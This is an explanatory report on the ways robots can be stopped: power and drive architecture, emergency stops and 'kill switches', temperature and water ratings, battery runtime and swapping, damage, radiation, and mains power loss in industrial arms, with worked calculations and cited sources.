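# How robots are stopped: operating limits, power loss, emergency stops and software sabotage

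## What keeps a robot running, and what does it mean to stop one?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, computes a response and moves. Examples include robot vacuums, arms that weld car bodies and humanoids that walk through hospitals. They all need energy, intact hardware and a stream of commands, and a robot that loses any of these will stop, or at least stop doing its job. Stopping a robot can mean anything from pausing it for a minute to destroying it.

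### From power to motion

A robot gets its energy from the mains or a battery. Motors cannot use either supply directly, so power electronics, which are circuits that convert and switch electric current, connect the supply to the motors. The most important of these circuits are the drives. Each drive feeds current to one motor and adjusts it many times a second. The motor then turns a joint or a wheel, usually through gears. Engineers call the motor and its gearing an actuator.

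The drive also needs commands from the controller, the computer that runs the robot's program. *Rogue Robots*, a 2017 study by Maggi, Quarta and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro and the Politecnico di Milano, describes the controller of an industrial arm as a stack of levels. The top level is the task the operator wants done, and the bottom is the servo level, which sets the current for each motor. An instruction such as "turn the first axis thirty degrees to the left" enters near the top and leaves at the bottom as a rapid series of current values. Sensors feed measurements back into this process. Encoders in the joints measure position, while cameras and laser scanners detect what is nearby. Communication links bring in new programs and orders from outside.

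So energy and commands reach the drive by separate routes. Many of the ways of stopping a robot described below differ in which of the two they interrupt.

If the power source fails, everything it powers eventually stops working, whatever the program was doing. If a drive fails, one joint loses its torque (turning force) but the controller keeps running. A well-designed controller will detect the fault and halt the other joints. A seized or broken actuator has a similar effect on a single joint or wheel.

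Losing the controller is less predictable, because the drives still have power but receive no new commands. Most designs include a watchdog, a timer that triggers a stop when an expected signal does not arrive. Without one, a drive may hold the last speed it received, and a wheeled machine would keep moving.

The effect of a sensor failure depends on which sensor fails. A typical servo drive cannot time its current correctly without the encoder signal, so it shuts down with a fault. If a camera fails, the motors can still move, and the robot stops only if its programmers made it stop when images are missing. False readings can be worse than missing ones because they may not trigger a fault.

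A robot often keeps running when its communications are cut. Maggi and colleagues explain that in automatic mode, an arm's controller runs a program already loaded from its own memory or from the operator's handheld unit, so the arm may go on welding after someone pulls out the network cable. A humanoid whose speech depends on a remote data centre might stop talking but keep walking. Cutting the network also blocks any stop command the owner tries to send over it, though a watchdog, if the robot has one, can stop the robot when messages no longer arrive.

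Humanoids have more layers of hardware and software than factory arms. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a survey of research on humanoid security, divides a humanoid into seven. The physical layer holds the actuators and the mechanical structure. Above it are sensing and perception, then data processing, which includes the real-time control loops, and then middleware, the software that passes messages between programs. Decision-making, applications and the social interface sit on top. Every other function depends on the physical components, which is the simplest argument for stopping a robot at that layer. Planning software cannot move a leg whose motor has no current. Shutting down an upper layer may leave the robot able to move; for example, a humanoid's legs still have power after its speech program crashes.

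### Four machines

Four kinds of robot differ enough to test any general statement about stopping. The table gives typical cases, and individual models vary.

| Machine | Source of energy | Usual surroundings | What happens when the power fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Small battery | A home | It stops where it is |
| Fixed industrial arm | Mains, through a control cabinet | A fenced cell in a factory | Brakes close and hold the joints |
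| Wheeled mobile robot | Larger battery | A warehouse, hospital or industrial site | It brakes or coasts to a halt, and may roll on a slope if it has no brake |
| Walking robot | Battery carried in the body | Factories, public places and, increasingly, homes | It usually falls |

The arm stays in place when it loses power because it has holding brakes, which electric power keeps open and which close when the power is cut. The vacuum doesn't need brakes like these because it is low, light and already on the floor. A walking robot needs power to stay upright, so it is the hardest of the three to stop safely throughout this report.

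One reason to build robots with legs despite that drawback is that they can reach places wheeled robots cannot. Wheeled and tracked robots do most of the automated inspection at electrical substations, but wheeled robots cannot reach about 30 percent of the inspection points, according to Tang (2026), in *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots*. Humanoid production is also rising quickly. Chinese firms built more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and an official at China's industry ministry expected the full-year total to exceed 100,000, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots* (2026).

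Where a robot works matters as much to stopping it as whether it has legs. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), industrial robots usually work behind barriers and under strict procedures, whereas humanoids often have no physical separation from people. Surve and colleagues call humanoids "perimeter-less assets", meaning that they work outside secured sites and anyone can walk up to them. A fence keeps people out of reach while an arm slows down, so a robot without one needs a better stop. Collaborative arms, which factories install next to workers, raised this problem well before humanoids did.

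### Physical and software methods

Physical methods of stopping a robot act on its energy, hardware or surroundings. They include pulling a plug, removing a battery, jamming a wheel and shutting a door in front of a robot vacuum. Software methods act on code, data or commands, for example by pressing "pause" in a phone app, revoking a robot's access to a server or planting malicious code in its controller.

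The border between them is blurred, and the emergency stop is the best example. A person presses a red button, which is about as physical as an action can be. On many modern machines the button does not itself break the circuit that feeds the motors. It sends a signal to a safety PLC, a programmable controller with redundant parts and self-checks that an independent body has certified for safety work. Logic in that device then opens a switch in the power supply, or activates a function in the drives called Safe Torque Off, which prevents the motors from producing torque whatever the main controller commands. So there is a physical act at one end, a physical removal of power at the other, and a program in the middle. (Some emergency stops first bring the robot to rest under control and only then cut the power.)

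Older machines did more of this with fixed wiring. Maggi and colleagues describe a gradual shift of safety devices from hardwired logic to software, which manufacturers find more flexible, and list it among the reasons to worry about security. This concern can be overstated, because a certified safety controller is very different from an ordinary computer running a robot's task program, and the two should fail independently if they are well engineered. But a person can't tell by looking at a red stop button how much software it depends on.

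Physical objects and actions can also affect a robot through its software. Some robot vacuums turn back at a magnetic strip on the floor only because their programs treat the sensor reading as a wall. Similarly, one of the attacks that Surve and colleagues catalogue uses light aimed at a laser scanner to create false distance readings. Code can also break hardware. Working on a real industrial arm in a laboratory, Maggi and colleagues combined several security flaws and showed that a remote attacker could damage the robot.

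Methods of stopping a robot differ in what they finally act on, which determines what each is called, and in what must be working for them to succeed. Pulling a plug within arm's reach requires almost nothing else to work. An emergency stop needs its button, wiring, safety logic and switches. An app needs a charged phone, a network, very often the manufacturer's servers, and a controller that still responds to commands.

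### What people call a kill switch

"Kill switch" is a loose everyday name for any built-in means of shutting a machine down. People use it for the red button on a machine, the radio transmitter that a test crew carries beside a legged robot, and the command a manufacturer sends to lock a stolen product remotely. "Emergency stop" is much narrower and means a manually operated safety function that halts hazardous motion and stays latched until someone resets it. A manufacturer's remote lock is not an emergency stop, because nobody standing near the machine can operate it.

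A Chinese proposal shows how loosely the term can be applied. On 2 December 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked for comments on a plan to write a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, lists a one-click function for turning off the robot's "emotional mode", along with limits on excessive emotional companionship and a requirement that users actively confirm any intimate physical contact.

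Retellings in other languages described this function more concretely. Global Times said users could use it "with one touch", and ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) called it a button. Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) says the option may be physical or digital, a detail that is not in the Xinhua report.

Whichever is right, a switch that only turns off emotional mode changes a software setting, even if it is a large red button on the robot's chest. The robot would stop simulating affection, or whatever the final standard counts as emotional mode, but its motors would keep their power. It could still walk, lift a patient or fall on someone. The instant off switch that China reportedly wants for humanoids would not make the machine go limp.

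Rules about motor power would fit more naturally in other standards in the same package. The ministry proposed nine projects together, including ones on electrical safety and mechanical safety, according to 周 and 张. None is binding yet. The comment period ran from 3 to 9 December, and ABC Color reports that 18 months are allowed for drafting.

### Who wants a robot stopped, and for what

People often confuse four aims when they discuss stopping robots, and a method that suits one can be useless or dangerous for another.

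A safe stop ends hazardous motion without hurting anyone. How quickly the robot stops matters, and so does how it supports its own weight and anything it is carrying. The stop should also leave the robot in working order, because its users will want to restart it, perhaps within minutes.

Lasting disablement means that the robot cannot run again without repair or somebody's permission. When this is the goal, an hour's delay may be acceptable and damage may be intended. A ransom attack is an unusual form, because the attacker disables the robot and then offers to restore it for payment.

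Covert sabotage requires the robot to keep running. Maggi and colleagues showed that an attacker could introduce small defects into the products a robot arm makes. Such an attack works only while the arm appears to be working normally, because a halt would bring a technician to the machine. Logic bombs, pieces of malicious code that lie dormant until a date or condition triggers them, can be used to sabotage a robot's work or to disable the robot.

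In a takeover, someone else's commands replace the owner's, which also requires a working robot. Whoever has taken control can order the robot to stop, which is probably why people so readily describe hacking a robot as a way of stopping it. They can also keep it moving and, for example, drive it into a wall.

Users and bystanders also have different ways to stop a robot. A user normally has a button, an app or a handheld control unit, and at home can often pick up a robot vacuum. A bystander has no password or training and may never have seen the model before, so the way to stop the robot must be visible and obvious. Bystanders matter much more with humanoids in public places than in a fenced factory.

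Owners think about whole fleets and the cost of downtime. A warehouse company with several hundred mobile robots may need to halt all of them from one desk and will want them back at work the same day. Makers can reach robots they sold years ago, either through software updates or through the remote maintenance units, or "service boxes", that Maggi and colleagues found vendors building into industrial robots.

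An attacker may try to use the same channels, or may be standing next to the machine with a tool. The attacker could be a soldier rather than a criminal, and a soldier would want to disable the robot without caring much whether it fell gently. China will require export licences for certain legged robots from 29 December 2026, officially because they can do military work, including reconnaissance and bomb disposal, Global Times reports.

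### The claim that stopping is mainly physical

Every robot needs energy, including to run its software, and a person can cut the supply without a password or any knowledge of the code. This may suggest that the methods for stopping robots are mainly physical, and that physical methods are more practical than software ones.

A review of research on humanoids offers only weak support for the same view. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity. But physical safety in those studies includes avoiding collisions and coping with falls, and software does much of this. The number of papers on a topic also doesn't show which methods work.

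The claim also combines several statements, some of which could be true while others are false. It might mean that most stopping devices in use today are physical, that physical devices fail less often, or that an untrained person can use them more easily. The answer may well differ between a robot vacuum under a sofa and a thousand delivery robots spread across a city. A useful test would specify the robot, the person and the aim, then compare whether acting on energy, hardware or surroundings achieves that aim faster and more dependably than acting on code.

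## What heat, cold, water and damage can a robot withstand?

Every robot has a temperature range in which its maker promises it will work, and many are also rated for dust and water resistance. If robots stopped reliably at the edge of that temperature range, a person could stop one by opening a window in winter or turning up the heating, without touching it or understanding its software. Whether this could work depends on how heat, cold and water affect the robot's components.

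### What makers promise

A robot's rated operating range is the range of temperatures in which its maker promises it will work. The table gives this range for five machines, based on their makers' documents. Boston Dynamics' *Embodied Manufacturing Intelligence* (2025) is a sales sheet for the humanoid Atlas, and the data sheet from AGIBOT (2025), a Shanghai company, covers the smaller humanoid X2. Boston Dynamics' *MFE Spot Connected Gas Detection Solution* (2026) covers Spot, a four-legged inspection robot. Universal Robots' *UR5e* (2025) covers a small arm that works next to people, and ABB's *IRB 6700* covers a large factory arm.

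| Robot | Maker | Rated operating range | Protection against dust and water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, humanoid | Boston Dynamics | −20 to 40 °C | IP67 |
| X2, humanoid | AGIBOT | −10 to 40 °C | None stated |
| Spot, four-legged | Boston Dynamics | −20 to 55 °C | IP54 |
| UR5e, small arm | Universal Robots | 0 to 50 °C | IP54 (arm), IP44 (control box) |
| IRB 6700, large arm | ABB | 5 to 50 °C | IP67 |

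Robot vacuums and most warehouse robots have narrower ranges, typically from a few degrees above freezing to about 40 °C, because their makers expect them to stay indoors.

The codes in the last column follow IEC 60529, the international standard that ABB's *Product manual* (2023) cites for a newer arm in the same family. IP stands for ingress protection. The first digit, from 0 to 6, rates protection against solids. A 4 means that a wire one millimetre thick can't get in, a 5 means that some dust gets in but not enough to interfere with the equipment, and a 6 means that no dust gets in. The second digit, from 0 to 9, rates protection against water. A 4 means that splashes from any direction do no harm, and a 7 means that the equipment survives half an hour under a metre of water.

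Rain should therefore not stop Spot, and a bucket of water would probably not stop Atlas. Boston Dynamics tells customers that they can spray Atlas to clean it. But a second digit of 7 means that equipment has passed the immersion test, not necessarily the jet tests for 5 and 6. Laboratories run these tests with clean water on equipment in good condition, so a worn seal or a badly closed battery bay could still let water in.

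Water that gets inside a robot connects electrical contacts that should stay separate. It might blow a fuse, disable a sensor, short-circuit the battery or do nothing until corrosion sets in weeks later. Water is a poor way to stop a robot because its effects are so unpredictable and because wetting a high-energy battery is dangerous.

### What cold does

Nearly all modern mobile robots run on lithium-ion batteries. These deliver current by moving lithium ions through a liquid, the electrolyte, from one electrode to the other. Cold thickens the liquid and slows the reactions at the electrodes, which raises the battery's internal resistance. The voltage left for the robot is

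V = V₀ − I × R

where V₀ is the battery's voltage at rest, I is the current the robot draws and R is the internal resistance.

Menlo's *Battery* lists a nominal 46.8 volts for the pack in the company's Asimov 1 robot, a maximum current of 31.5 amperes and a discharge cut-off at 35.75 volts. Suppose the pack has an internal resistance of 0.1 ohm at room temperature (an illustrative value). At maximum current it loses about 3 volts, which leaves the output well above the cut-off. If cold raises the resistance to 0.4 ohm, the loss grows to 12.6 volts and the output drops to 34.2 volts, below the cut-off. The protection circuit may then disconnect the pack while it still holds plenty of charge. At 2 amperes the same cold pack would lose less than a volt, so a cold robot is more likely to lose power while climbing a step, which draws more current, than while standing still.

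Most of the decline is gradual, though. AGIBOT includes −10 °C in the X2's rated range but warns in a footnote that performance and endurance drop at that temperature.

Charging a lithium-ion battery in the cold permanently reduces its capacity. During charging, lithium ions normally move into the gaps between the layers of the graphite electrode. In a cold cell, they arrive faster than the graphite can absorb them, and some form lithium metal on its surface. In bad cases, the metal grows into needles that pierce the separator between the electrodes and cause an internal short circuit, which can start a fire. Battery electronics therefore block charging at temperatures where discharging is still safe. Husqvarna's *In which temperatures can I use my BLi battery?* gives the limits for a garden-tool battery, which supplies current down to a battery temperature of −10 °C but does not charge below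 5 °C.

Spot has the same gap. It can operate at temperatures down to −20 °C, but Boston Dynamics rates its standard charger only from 0 to 45 °C. Charging may still be possible below freezing. *Spot Dock*, a Boston Dynamics sheet from before the dock went on sale, gives a range of −20 to 35 °C for the docking station. These are air temperatures, and the battery of a robot that has just finished its rounds is warmer than the air.

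According to *Spot specifications*, another data sheet for the robot, its operator must switch it on at 0 °C or above, but it can then work at −20 °C. The heat of its own motors and electronics also explains this difference. Freezing weather is therefore a bigger problem for a robot that has been switched off overnight than for one already walking.

Cold also stiffens the grease in a robot's gears, so the motors need more current to turn the joints, and the battery has to supply it when its resistance is highest. Factory arms run on mains power instead of batteries, so stiff grease may be part of the reason the arms in the table have higher minimum temperatures than the legged robots. Another reason is that factories are heated, so makers have little reason to test the arms in freezing temperatures. Moisture becomes a problem when a cold robot comes indoors, because water condenses on it.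 Universal Robots allows up to 90 percent humidity for the UR5e, but only without condensation.

### What heat does

In the common types of electric motor, torque rises roughly in proportion to current. The copper winding also turns part of the electrical energy into heat, at a rate of

P = I² × R

where R is now the resistance of the winding. A winding of 0.5 ohm carrying 4 amperes produces 8 watts of heat. At 8 amperes it produces 32 watts, so twice the torque costs four times the heat. A motor that holds a load still does no mechanical work at all, and everything it draws becomes heat. A humanoid that stands with bent knees is warming its knee motors the whole time.

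Drives protect the motor winding in two stages. A sensor in the motor, or a calculation based on recent current, estimates the winding's temperature. At a first threshold, the drive lowers the maximum current (thermal derating), which weakens the joint. If the temperature keeps rising, the drive cuts out and reports a fault. A fixed arm's brakes then hold the joint. A walking robot may fall before the drive cuts out, because a derated knee might not have enough torque to recover from a stumble.

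Warm air reduces a motor's continuous torque only modestly. Suppose a winding can safely reach 120 °C. It can warm up by 100 degrees in a room at 20 °C but only by 80 in a room at 40 °C, so the permissible heat falls to 80 percent. Because heat depends on the square of the current, the permissible current falls only to the square root of 0.8, or about 89 percent. The motor therefore loses around a tenth of its continuous torque when the room is 20 degrees warmer.

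How much heat a robot can withstand depends heavily on its workload. ABB lowers the IRB 6700's maximum air temperature from 50 to 40 °C when the arm tends a high-speed press, because fast, repeated movements leave less margin for hot air. ABB also describes a supervision function that prevents overheating in intensive use. Humanoids have less margin for heat. Sofiyan (2025) explains in *Humanoid robots are tripping over their high energy demands* that temperatures can reach 50 °C during demanding tasks, and a compact body has little surface to shed the heat. Fans and liquid cooling help but use energy themselves.

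Heat also slows charging considerably. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications*, a docked Spot reaches 80 percent charge in about 50 minutes at 25 °C and in about two and a half hours at 35 °C. The robot runs for roughly 90 minutes on a full battery, so an 80 percent charge should last about 72 minutes. A Spot that alternated between the dock and its rounds could therefore work about 59 percent of the time at the lower temperature and 32 percent at the higher one. A heatwave could cut the output of a fleet of these robots by nearly half even if none of them shut down.

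Processors slow down automatically when they get hot, and the capacitors in power supplies age faster. A common rule of thumb is that a 10 °C rise halves the life of an electrolytic capacitor. This ageing may mean repairs years later, but it won't stop a robot immediately.

### Could the weather stop a robot?

Robots can survive conditions beyond their rated range because makers leave a margin, though its size varies a lot. Husqvarna recommends its tool battery for air temperatures up to 40 °C, but the battery keeps supplying current until its own temperature reaches 70 °C. ABB allows an IRB 6700 arm to be transported or stored at up to 70 °C for as long as 24 hours, and the arm should still work afterwards.

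Ratings can also change while a product stays on sale. Boston Dynamics' *Government & Public Safety Kit* (2023) listed Spot's upper limit as 45 °C. Three years later it was 55 °C, with the same battery capacity and IP54 rating. The company may have improved parts inside the robot, or it may have learned from experience that the old limit was cautious.

In early 2026 the Chinese maker Unitree announced that one of its G1 humanoids had walked across snow in Xinjiang at about −47 °C, well below the usual operating range for robots. The robot wore a padded jacket and Unitree ran the walk as a publicity event, so it is not evidence that any G1 could do the same in ordinary winter use. It does suggest that clothing and waste heat can protect a robot from air much colder than an open window could let in.

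Heating or cooling a room is also too slow to stop a robot that is about to hit someone. Atlas weighs 90 kilograms. If it stores heat about as well as aluminium does, changing its temperature by one degree takes some 81,000 joules. If it also has two square metres of surface and stands in still air, it exchanges about 10 watts per square metre with the room for each degree of difference between them. Its temperature would then take a little over an hour to move 63 percent of the way to the room's. This is a rough estimate, and the robot's own heat would shorten the time in a hot room and lengthen it in a cold one.

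A room hot enough to exceed Spot's rating would be dangerous for the people in it. Changing the temperature can help against robots that are parked or need to recharge, and it can make a fleet less productive. But it is nearly useless for stopping a moving robot on demand, because the robot might slow down, fall over or carry on, and the person who changed the temperature could not predict which.

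Darkness has similar drawbacks. Boston Dynamics says Spot's terrain sensing needs more than 2 lux, roughly the light of late dusk. But a legged robot can keep walking by using readings from its joints, so switching off the lights may leave it moving and less able to avoid obstacles, which is worse than leaving the lights on.

### Damage and interference

Damage works faster than weather, but its effect depends on which component it reaches.

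The effect of an actuator failure depends on how many joints must work together. A single jammed wheel usually stops a robot vacuum, and a legged robot with a dead knee is likely to fall, while an industrial arm normally just halts. These failures need not be permanent. Boston Dynamics claims that a technician can replace any of Atlas's limbs in the field in under five minutes, so an owner with spare parts might soon have a damaged robot back at work.

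Cables bend every time a joint moves, so they wear out even if nobody tampers with them. A clean break in a motor cable takes away one joint's torque. A partial break is harder to diagnose because the connection comes and goes as the robot changes position, and a technician may find nothing wrong while the machine is standing still. Breaks in safety wiring are easier to detect because ABB and other makers duplicate the circuits and monitor them. When one circuit breaks, its signal no longer matches the other's, and the controller can stop the arm.

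Dirt, glare or a blow can disable sensors. Cameras matter most on a remote-controlled machine, because the operator has to stop if they cannot see.

Distance, thick walls and interference from other transmitters can break a robot's radio link. This usually strands a robot that a person is driving, but one running a stored program may be unaffected by losing a radio link or a network cable. Deliberately jamming radio signals is illegal in many countries.

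Strong electromagnetic fields can damage electronics directly. *Operational Safety*, a third-party guide to using Spot, warns that exposure to severe electrical and electromagnetic environments may cause hidden damage and later failures. A robot could walk out of a high-voltage site with no visible damage and break down on another day. This delay is a reason to inspect the robot after exposure, and it also makes such fields an unreliable way to stop one.

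The best-known counts of mobile robot failures come from tracked and wheeled machines of the 1990s and early 2000s. *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (2005), by Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy, combined ten studies of 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle, most of them from military tests and search and rescue. The average time between failures was 6 to 20 hours, and there were 35 failures in 32 days during one set of trials. Effectors, the parts that move the vehicle or handle objects, caused half of the failures in one study, and the control system caused 54 percent in another. Limited radio range was another common problem.

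These robots were fragile in rough terrain and broke down constantly even when nobody was attacking them. But no single component was the weak point across all models, so someone trying to stop a robot by damaging it could not count on the same target working every time. Carlson and Murphy also separated failures that ended a mission from those that only degraded it, and a robot with a fault often continued.

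Today's robots are much better built, but comparable counts for humanoids are hard to find. One comes from the humanoid half-marathon in Beijing in April 2025, where six of the 21 robots that started finished, with human handlers beside them and battery changes allowed. Humanoids have improved quickly since then, and a race strains motors and batteries more than most jobs do, so the result is weak evidence of how a robot would hold up sorting parts in a factory.

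### Radiation

Ionising radiation affects electronics in two main ways. Over time it leaves trapped charge in the thin insulating layers of transistors, until the transistors no longer switch when they should. A single particle can also flip a bit in memory, which may crash a program without lasting harm. Radiation also makes camera images noisy and dark, and turns plastics and cable insulation brittle.

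Engineers measure absorbed radiation in grays. Without treatment, a dose of 4 to 5 grays over a short time kills about half of the people who receive it. Ordinary commercial chips often keep working up to tens or hundreds of grays. This tolerance is why crews send robots into damaged reactors, and it makes radiation an impractical way to stop a robot.

At Chernobyl in 1986, a West German remote-controlled machine called Joker failed soon after crews began using it among highly radioactive debris on the roof. Robots have had more failures, of more kinds, at Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down in 2011. In October 2011 the operator, TEPCO, lost a tracked robot called Quince inside the reactor 2 building after its communication cable broke. In April 2015 a snake-like robot got stuck in a gap in a metal grating under reactor 1. In February 2017 TEPCO withdrew a cleaning robot from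 reactor 2 after about two hours because its camera picture had darkened, which the company attributed to radiation. A week later another robot in the same reactor could no longer move one of its tracks, and TEPCO left it there.

Radiation clearly caused only one of these four Fukushima losses and retreats, that of the cleaning robot. A broken cable and bad ground stopped the others, as they might have in any collapsed building. Radiation stopped few robots partly because the engineers knew about it and had chosen or shielded the electronics accordingly, but they could not know in advance where the debris lay.

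### A robot designed to be immobilised

Satyress, a small Californian start-up, has made weak points part of the design of ThreeHalves, its remote-controlled robot with a humanlike upper body on four legs. The robot is intended for forestry and disaster sites. It became famous in July 2026, but the company had put the material on its website more than a year earlier, according to The Debrief's *It’s Obviously Quite Over the Top*.

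ThreeHalves is designed with pin locks on all its joints and air reservoirs in its body. If the air pressure drops, the pins engage and lock the joints, much as a holding brake engages when it loses electricity. Dezeen's *Satyress designs centaur-like robot to give workers “superpowers” for dangerous jobs* describes company graphics that show a knife and a gun as ways of piercing the robot. The robot is also meant to have an ordinary emergency stop button on its body.

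The company's reasoning is the claim about physical methods in its purest form. A representative told The Debrief that nobody can guarantee software or controls against ever failing, and that a lock which works from a distance stops the robot without necessarily wrecking it. Satyress counts the robot's size as a safety feature too. Its horns slow it down considerably in a standard doorway, and larger ones would keep it out altogether. (Dezeen reports that the present horns already do so.)

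None of this has been tested. The Debrief established that ThreeHalves is not yet a functional robot, that Satyress is still testing components and that a commercial version is more than two years away. The founder has acknowledged that the prototype has no working legs, according to Newsbeast's *Viral το τρομακτικό ρομπότ-«κένταυρος» με αλυσοπρίονο*, which relays an interview in the New York Post. Some people online thought the robot was an art project, as Newsweek reported in *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026), but the company insists it is not a prank.

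The idea still has some merit. A button on the robot's body is little use to someone who cannot safely reach it, and a lock that closes when pressure escapes needs no network, password or working controller. Locked legs might also keep a four-legged robot standing when a loss of torque alone would let it collapse. But if the pins engaged in mid-stride, a rigid machine weighing about 110 kilograms could topple over. Pictures of ThreeHalves show it holding a petrol chainsaw, which has its own engine, so locking the arm would not stop it. A shot could also miss the robot or hit a bystander, and Newsweek points out that firing it might be illegal.

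## How long does a robot's power last, and what happens when it is cut?

A battery-powered robot stops if nobody recharges it, and an industrial arm on mains power stops soon after the supply fails. Whether this helps someone stop a robot depends on how long they have to wait and what the machine does after it loses power.

### Running time

A robot's running time on one charge is

t = E / P

where E is the energy in its battery, in watt-hours, and P is the average power it draws, in watts. AGIBOT gives about 500 watt-hours and a typical consumption of 240 watts for its X2 humanoid, which works out at about 2.1 hours. The company's own figure is about 2 hours, from a slow walking test in its laboratory. Owners would probably get less, because few people run a battery completely flat. A robot that went back to its charger with 15 percent left would have used 425 watt-hours and worked for about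 an hour and three quarters.

The same formula gives a robot's average power when its maker publishes only the battery capacity and runtime. Unitree lists 972 watt-hours and about 3 hours for its larger H2 Plus, so it draws about 324 watts on average. Its main computing module can use up to 130 watts, which would be 40 percent of that total. A humanoid therefore uses a good deal of energy even when standing still.

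The humanoid figures in the table come from the makers. Those for the vacuum and the warehouse robot are rough values for the class.

| Machine | Stored energy | Running time | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | 50–100 Wh | 1–3 hours | 30–70 W |
| Wheeled warehouse robot | 1–2 kWh | 8–12 hours | 100–200 W |
| X2, small humanoid | 500 Wh | 2 hours | 240 W |
| H2 Plus, large humanoid | 972 Wh | 3 hours | 324 W |
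| Atlas, large humanoid | Not stated | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting | Not stated |

Wheeled robots last longer mainly because the floor carries their weight, whereas a humanoid's leg motors have to hold it up.

How long a robot runs depends as much on the work it does as on its battery. Boston Dynamics quotes 4 hours for Atlas but only 2 with heavy lifting. The battery is the same, so the lifting must double the average power. A robot vacuum also runs for less time when its owner turns up the suction. A robot with little to do could run for longer than its maker's figure, so that figure is a poor guide for somebody waiting for the robot to run down.

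### Docking and battery swapping

Battery life limits a robot's running time only if the robot cannot recharge itself. Robot vacuums have for years returned to their docks without help, but a robot still has to stop working while it charges.

Battery swapping removes most of that pause. In July 2025 the Shenzhen company UBTECH announced a humanoid that changes its own battery without switching off, which EyeShenzhen's *Walker S2 swaps its own battery without powering down* (2025) called a world first. UBTECH says the robot can run on either of its two batteries, a swap takes less than three minutes, and software chooses between swapping and charging according to how urgent the work is. Ngo's *China debuts world's first humanoid robot that changes its own batteries* (2025) reports that in the company's video the robot puts its empty pack into a charging dock and takes a fresh one. It adds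 that the robot switches to the backup automatically if the main battery fails. Removing or breaking one battery would therefore not be enough to stop the robot.

Airbus agreed in 2026 to buy some of these robots for aircraft assembly, and the chipmaker Texas Instruments has also bought some. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes such partnerships so far as pilots and concept tests.

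Boston Dynamics (2026) announced that the production version of Atlas also walks to a charging station, swaps its own batteries and goes back to work. The swap takes 3 minutes, and a pack charges in an hour and a half. If each pack lasts 4 hours, Atlas could work almost 99 percent of the time, ignoring the walk to the station. One spare pack is enough, because it finishes charging long before the robot needs it. Even when the robot does heavy lifting, the spare is ready half an hour early.

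With battery swapping, how long a robot can keep working depends on the charger and its electricity supply. If the charging station loses power and there is no spare pack, an Atlas on light work can continue for whatever remains of its current pack's four hours. In a large fleet whose robots had swapped packs at random times, about half would still be working two hours after the chargers failed.

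A single spare makes the sum slightly more complicated, because it has been charging only since the last swap. If it charges at a steady rate, the time left is

(4 − t) + 4 × t / 1.5

for the first hour and a half, and (4 − t) + 4 after that. The result is 4 hours just after a swap, when the spare is still empty. It rises to 6.5 hours at the moment the spare is full and falls back to 4 just before the next swap. The table gives the same calculation for heavy lifting and for a bigger stock of packs.

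| Spare packs at the station | Light work | Heavy lifting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 4 hours | 0 to 2 hours |
| One, in normal rotation | 4 to 6.5 hours | 2 to 2.5 hours |
| Five, all full | 20 to 24 hours | 10 to 12 hours |

This assumes the station can release its packs without mains power. If an electric latch holds them in place, the first row applies no matter how many packs are inside.

Cutting power to the chargers is therefore far too slow to protect anyone from a moving robot, but it could stop a whole fleet within a day if nobody reconnects the chargers and the robots cannot reach others. It may be hard to keep the robots from reaching other chargers, because the Atlas charger runs on 110 volts, roughly the voltage of an ordinary American wall socket. A site with a backup generator might also keep its charging stations running through a power cut.

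### What happens when a factory arm loses its supply

Most industrial arms have no battery that could move them, so they lose power much faster when the mains supply is cut. The control cabinet converts alternating current from the mains into direct current and stores a little energy in capacitors. This part of the circuit, called the DC link or DC bus, supplies the drives that power the motors. In one common ABB cabinet it operates at between 400 and 700 volts, according to Interactive Training Systems' *Robot Safety*, a course for maintenance staff.

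When the mains fails, the capacitors supply the drives for a fraction of a second. A capacitor stores

E = ½ × C × V²

where C is its capacitance and V the voltage. One millifarad at 600 volts (illustrative values) holds 180 joules, which motors drawing 3 kilowatts would use up in 0.06 seconds. Such a small reserve is one reason why robots can be sensitive to disturbances that people barely notice. The American research institute EPRI warns in *Power Quality Impacts on Robotic Automation Systems* that arms are exposed to brief dips and interruptions on the public grid.

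Once the voltage falls too far, the drives can no longer produce torque. The holding brakes lose their current at about the same time, and springs press them shut. If the arm was moving, it keeps moving until the brakes have absorbed its momentum, which strains them. According to *Precautions for Safe Use*, a servo motor manual, machine builders must provide a separate stopping mechanism, because a holding brake is only meant to hold. Mecademic's *Safety*, a chapter of the manual for the small Meca500 arm, warns that braking the arm without slowing it first will damage it permanently. An arm that loses power while moving fast may therefore need repair.

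The controller often has its own energy reserve. A user in the ABB forum thread *UPS for IRC 5* explained that a large capacitor gives the computer just enough energy to save its state before it shuts down, but it does not keep the arm running.

Some factories want a robot to finish its cycle before it shuts down in a power cut. Omron's *Power interruptions on robot lines are expensive* advertises uninterruptible power supplies for this purpose, which take over when the mains fails. Someone who switched off the building's electricity might then still see the arm complete its movement. A switch between the backup unit and the robot would cut off the backup power too.

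When a robot arm loses power, its gripper may drop what it is holding. Omron's *Techman Robot Safety Manual*, which covers a collaborative arm, warns of this and suggests giving the gripper an independent power supply. Many grippers run on compressed air instead of electricity, so what they do depends on their valves and on how long the pressure lasts.

Finally, the capacitors hold some charge after the robot has stopped moving. The drive maker SEW-Eurodrive, in *Dangerous voltage due to charged capacitors*, tells electricians to wait 10 minutes before starting work. Schneider Electric's *Information About Replacing Parts* specifies 15 minutes, after which the technician must check that the voltage is below 42.4 volts. The capacitors may still be charged even when the indicator light is off. If the voltage started at 600 volts and halved every three minutes, it would take between 11 and 12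 minutes to fall below 42.4 volts.

### Arms with and without brakes

Gravity still pulls on an arm when its power is cut, and whether the arm drops depends on which joints have brakes. The Techman arm has a brake on every joint, and all of them lock in an emergency stop.

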